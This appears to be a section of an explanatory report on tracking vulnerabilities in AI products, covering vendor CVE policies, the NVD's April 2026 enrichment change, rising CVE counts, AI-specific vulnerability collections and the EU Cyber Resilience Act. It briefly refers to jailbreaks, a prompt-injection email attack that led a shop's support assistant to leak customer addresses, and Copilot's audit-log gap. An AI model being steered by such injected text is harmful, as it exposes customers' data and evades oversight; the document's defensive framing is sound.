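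Vendors also fix hosted services without publishing a record, as Microsoft did with the gap in Copilot's audit log. Customers have nothing to install for these fixes, but the CVE Program recommends assigning a CVE number when anyone other than the supplier has to assess the risk, as Copilot's customers had to. OpenAI (2025) states that it will generally not reserve CVE numbers for server-side issues. Its policy covers only flaws that outsiders report and excludes hallucinations and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its safety rules).

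A researcher can get around a refusal by publishing the flaw, which sends the matter to a Root, but this takes persistence, and publication may conflict with the terms of a reward programme. Vendors accept many AI flaws through such programmes. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) extracts 140 mentions of AI-specific vulnerabilities from vendors' disclosure policies. It finds that 91% of those concerning whole AI systems were eligible, while the policies treated flaws in AI features less consistently. A vendor can therefore accept a report, pay for it and fix the flaw without telling its customers.

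### The NVD's change in April 2026

NIST used to aim to enrich every entry in the NVD. On 15 April 2026 it began to give priority to three groups:

- flaws in the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue of CISA, the US cybersecurity agency
- flaws in software that the US federal government uses
- flaws in critical software, as a 2021 executive order defines it

The other entries still appear, but are labelled as not scheduled for enrichment by NIST. NIST (2026) explains that submissions grew by 263% between 2020 and 2025 and were nearly a third higher in early 2026 than a year earlier. NIST enriched almost 42,000 entries in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, and still fell behind. It moved its backlog of entries from before 1 March 2026 into the unscheduled group and stopped routinely adding its own severity score where the CNA had supplied one. Anyone can email NIST to request enrichment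 of a particular entry.

AI packages have no category of their own in the new scheme. Help Net Security's *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog, will enrich only highest-risk CVEs* (2026) lists categories of critical software that include operating systems, web browsers, network tools and backup software, but not agent frameworks, MCP servers or document stores for RAG. An agent that can open a command shell arguably still fits the underlying definition, which covers software with privileged access to computing resources. PyTorch or LangChain could qualify if a federal agency uses them, but a company cannot easily check this. A flaw in an AI tool can also qualify once attackers exploit it, as happened with Langflow in 2025, but a company would want the details before then.

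Tenable's *As the NVD scales back CVE enrichment* warns that the change hurts organisations whose scanning depends on the NVD's product data. Tenable sells vulnerability scanners, so it benefits from this concern, but the technical point is correct. If NIST has not scheduled a CVE for enrichment, a platform that waits for NIST's CPE statement may never match that CVE to the organisation's inventory.

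A platform that reads the CVE records directly loses less information. The CNAs that published the November 2026 records for REMS and DeepSeek-Reasonix had already included a vulnerability type, severity scores and affected versions. CISA had added that there was a public demonstration of each attack and that neither attack was easy to automate.

However, the CNAs' data can be inconsistent or late. The DeepSeek-Reasonix summary covers all versions up to 2.52.0, but the list of affected versions starts at 2.0, and the original report concerned version 1.17.8. A platform that used the list would show a company running 1.17.8 as unaffected. The REMS flaw became public on 20 September but did not get a CVE record until 11 November, so a platform that relied on CVE records would have missed it for 52 days.

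At a July forum held by the CVE Program (2026), Aubrey Olandt of Red Hat blamed false matches on inconsistent product names and incomplete identifiers. Olandt recommended using package URLs, which identify a package by its source and name, in both inventories and searches. Package URLs would suit LiteLLM and LangChain well because both come from a public package index.

### More than 100,000 flaws in a year

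The number of records is growing faster than forecasters expected. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026) reports that the incident response association FIRST forecast 50,000 new records for 2026 and Jerry Gamblin, an engineer at Cisco, forecast 70,135. The 2026 total had passed 100,000 by mid-November, more than twice the total for all of 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). Gamblin had counted an average of 174 a day up to spring. For the total to reach 100,000, the average since then must have been about 380 a day.

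These figures cover software in general, and there is no count of how many of the flaws are in LLM applications. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to people using AI to find flaws in every kind of program. Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, had to use a system of AI agents to sort the records from 2021 to 2025 into flaws unrelated to AI, flaws in the AI supply chain and attacks on AI itself.

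VulnCheck estimates that attackers exploit about 1.4% of flaws, much the same share as before. That would be about 1,400 of the first 100,000, compared with fewer than 700 for 2025. At the July forum, Robert Hansen of Rude Evidence argued that disclosures are growing much faster than the number of flaws attackers use. A steady share of a doubled total means twice as many exploited flaws, so both can be right only if they count exploitation differently or over different periods. Because the share is low, the shop has reason to rank matches by evidence of exploitation before severity. This approach is weaker for flaws in the shop's own code, which no public catalogue of exploited flaws covers.

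Maintainers fix flaws more slowly than AI finds them. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws that its AI has found. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports on a critical review by VulnCheck, which counted 217 flaws marked fixed and 4,866 more reported to maintainers. About 4% were therefore fixed, compared with 38% of high-risk LLM findings at Cobalt's customers. However, those customers owned the software, while many open-source maintainers are volunteers. Some of the 4,866 flaws may also have been reported recently, or fixed without an update to the ledger.

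AI could also speed up repair. Chris Nims of the bank Capital One told the July forum that about 80% of the AI-written fixes he discussed needed no changes, although people still reviewed them. Other speakers said some maintainers receive long, duplicate or mistaken AI-written reports and have no staff to sort them.

Partly for this reason, the CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* sets conditions under which leading AI companies may assign CVE IDs to flaws they find in others' software. The companies must supply reproducible evidence, have a person validate each finding and, where feasible, propose a fix. If the software's supplier is itself a CNA, they must let the supplier assign the ID. The pilot runs for six months before a review.

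### Collections made for AI

In *No CVE, no problem*, a post for the security company Zafran, Keller argues that AI vulnerabilities have no standard comparable to CVE numbers, which defenders use to connect advisories, scanners and patches. Four public collections partly fill this gap.

| Collection | What an entry describes | Use in a vulnerability platform |
|---|---|---|
| AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) | A weakness in an AI system, with an identifier and a short description | Possible to import, but few entries |
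| MITRE ATLAS | A technique for attacking AI systems | Labels for findings and attack tests |
| AI Incident Database | A harmful or risky event, with the reports about it | Possible to download in full, but useful mainly as background |
| OECD's incident monitor | An event in the news, with labels generated by AI | Background on kinds of harm |

AVID comes closest to a list of flaws. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) counts 40 vulnerabilities on AVID's public website, all numbered in 2022 or 2023. It also notes that AVID concentrates on the development phase and does not cover deployment. A company that imported AVID would therefore learn little about the agents it runs today.

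The ATLAS entry on prompt injection describes a technique that works against many products, so it has no affected version and is never marked as fixed. The shop's platform could attach the ATLAS label to the tester's email attack and then retrieve every finding that involves the same technique, even when the CWE types differ.

Both incident collections record Copilot's log gap, a flaw that has no CVE number. The AI Incident Database entry reproduces Pistachio's account in full. OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Enables Undetectable Access to Sensitive Files* groups six news articles and labels the harm as economic, reputational and a matter of human rights. Its AI-generated explanation classes the event as an incident but notes that nobody had reported direct harm, so these labels are a poor basis for ranking a company's risks. A platform could not match either entry with an inventory by version,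 but staff could find both by searching for "Copilot".

None of these systems is well suited to recording a flaw that affects models from several companies. Under the CVE Program's rules, products should get separate CVE numbers unless they share the vulnerable code. A jailbreak that works on five companies' models could therefore need five records, and each company could refuse. *FLARE-AI* (2026) proposes a reporting system for such cases. Its form adapts to the type of flaw and produces machine-readable reports, so several companies could receive the same report.

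### The EU's reporting duty

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to report a vulnerability in their products once they learn that attackers are exploiting it. The Act covers "products with digital elements", which means most connected hardware and software sold in the EU. Article 14 requires an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days after a fix or other remedy is available. Severe security incidents have the same first two deadlines, but the final report is due a month after the 72-hour notification.

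Manufacturers file these reports through a single platform run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, which passes them to the responsible national response team. The Act's reporting duty took effect on 11 September 2026 and covers products already on the market. Most of the Act's other requirements apply from 11 December 2027. ENISA was due to have the platform ready by the September date, but no source cited here confirms that it opened on time.

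If the shop had bought its support assistant as a software product, the seller would have to report an attack like the one on line 5. Because the shop built the assistant for itself, it has no such duty under this Act, though it could still have to report a leak of customers' addresses under data protection law. The Act also mostly excludes online services that are not part of a product, including many hosted chatbots.

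The reports are not public. ENISA adds a flaw to the European vulnerability database after a remedy is available, if the flaw is publicly known and the manufacturer agrees. However, manufacturers must tell affected users about an exploited flaw and what to do about it, in a machine-readable format where appropriate. A customer's vulnerability platform could import a machine-readable notice even if the flaw has no CVE number.
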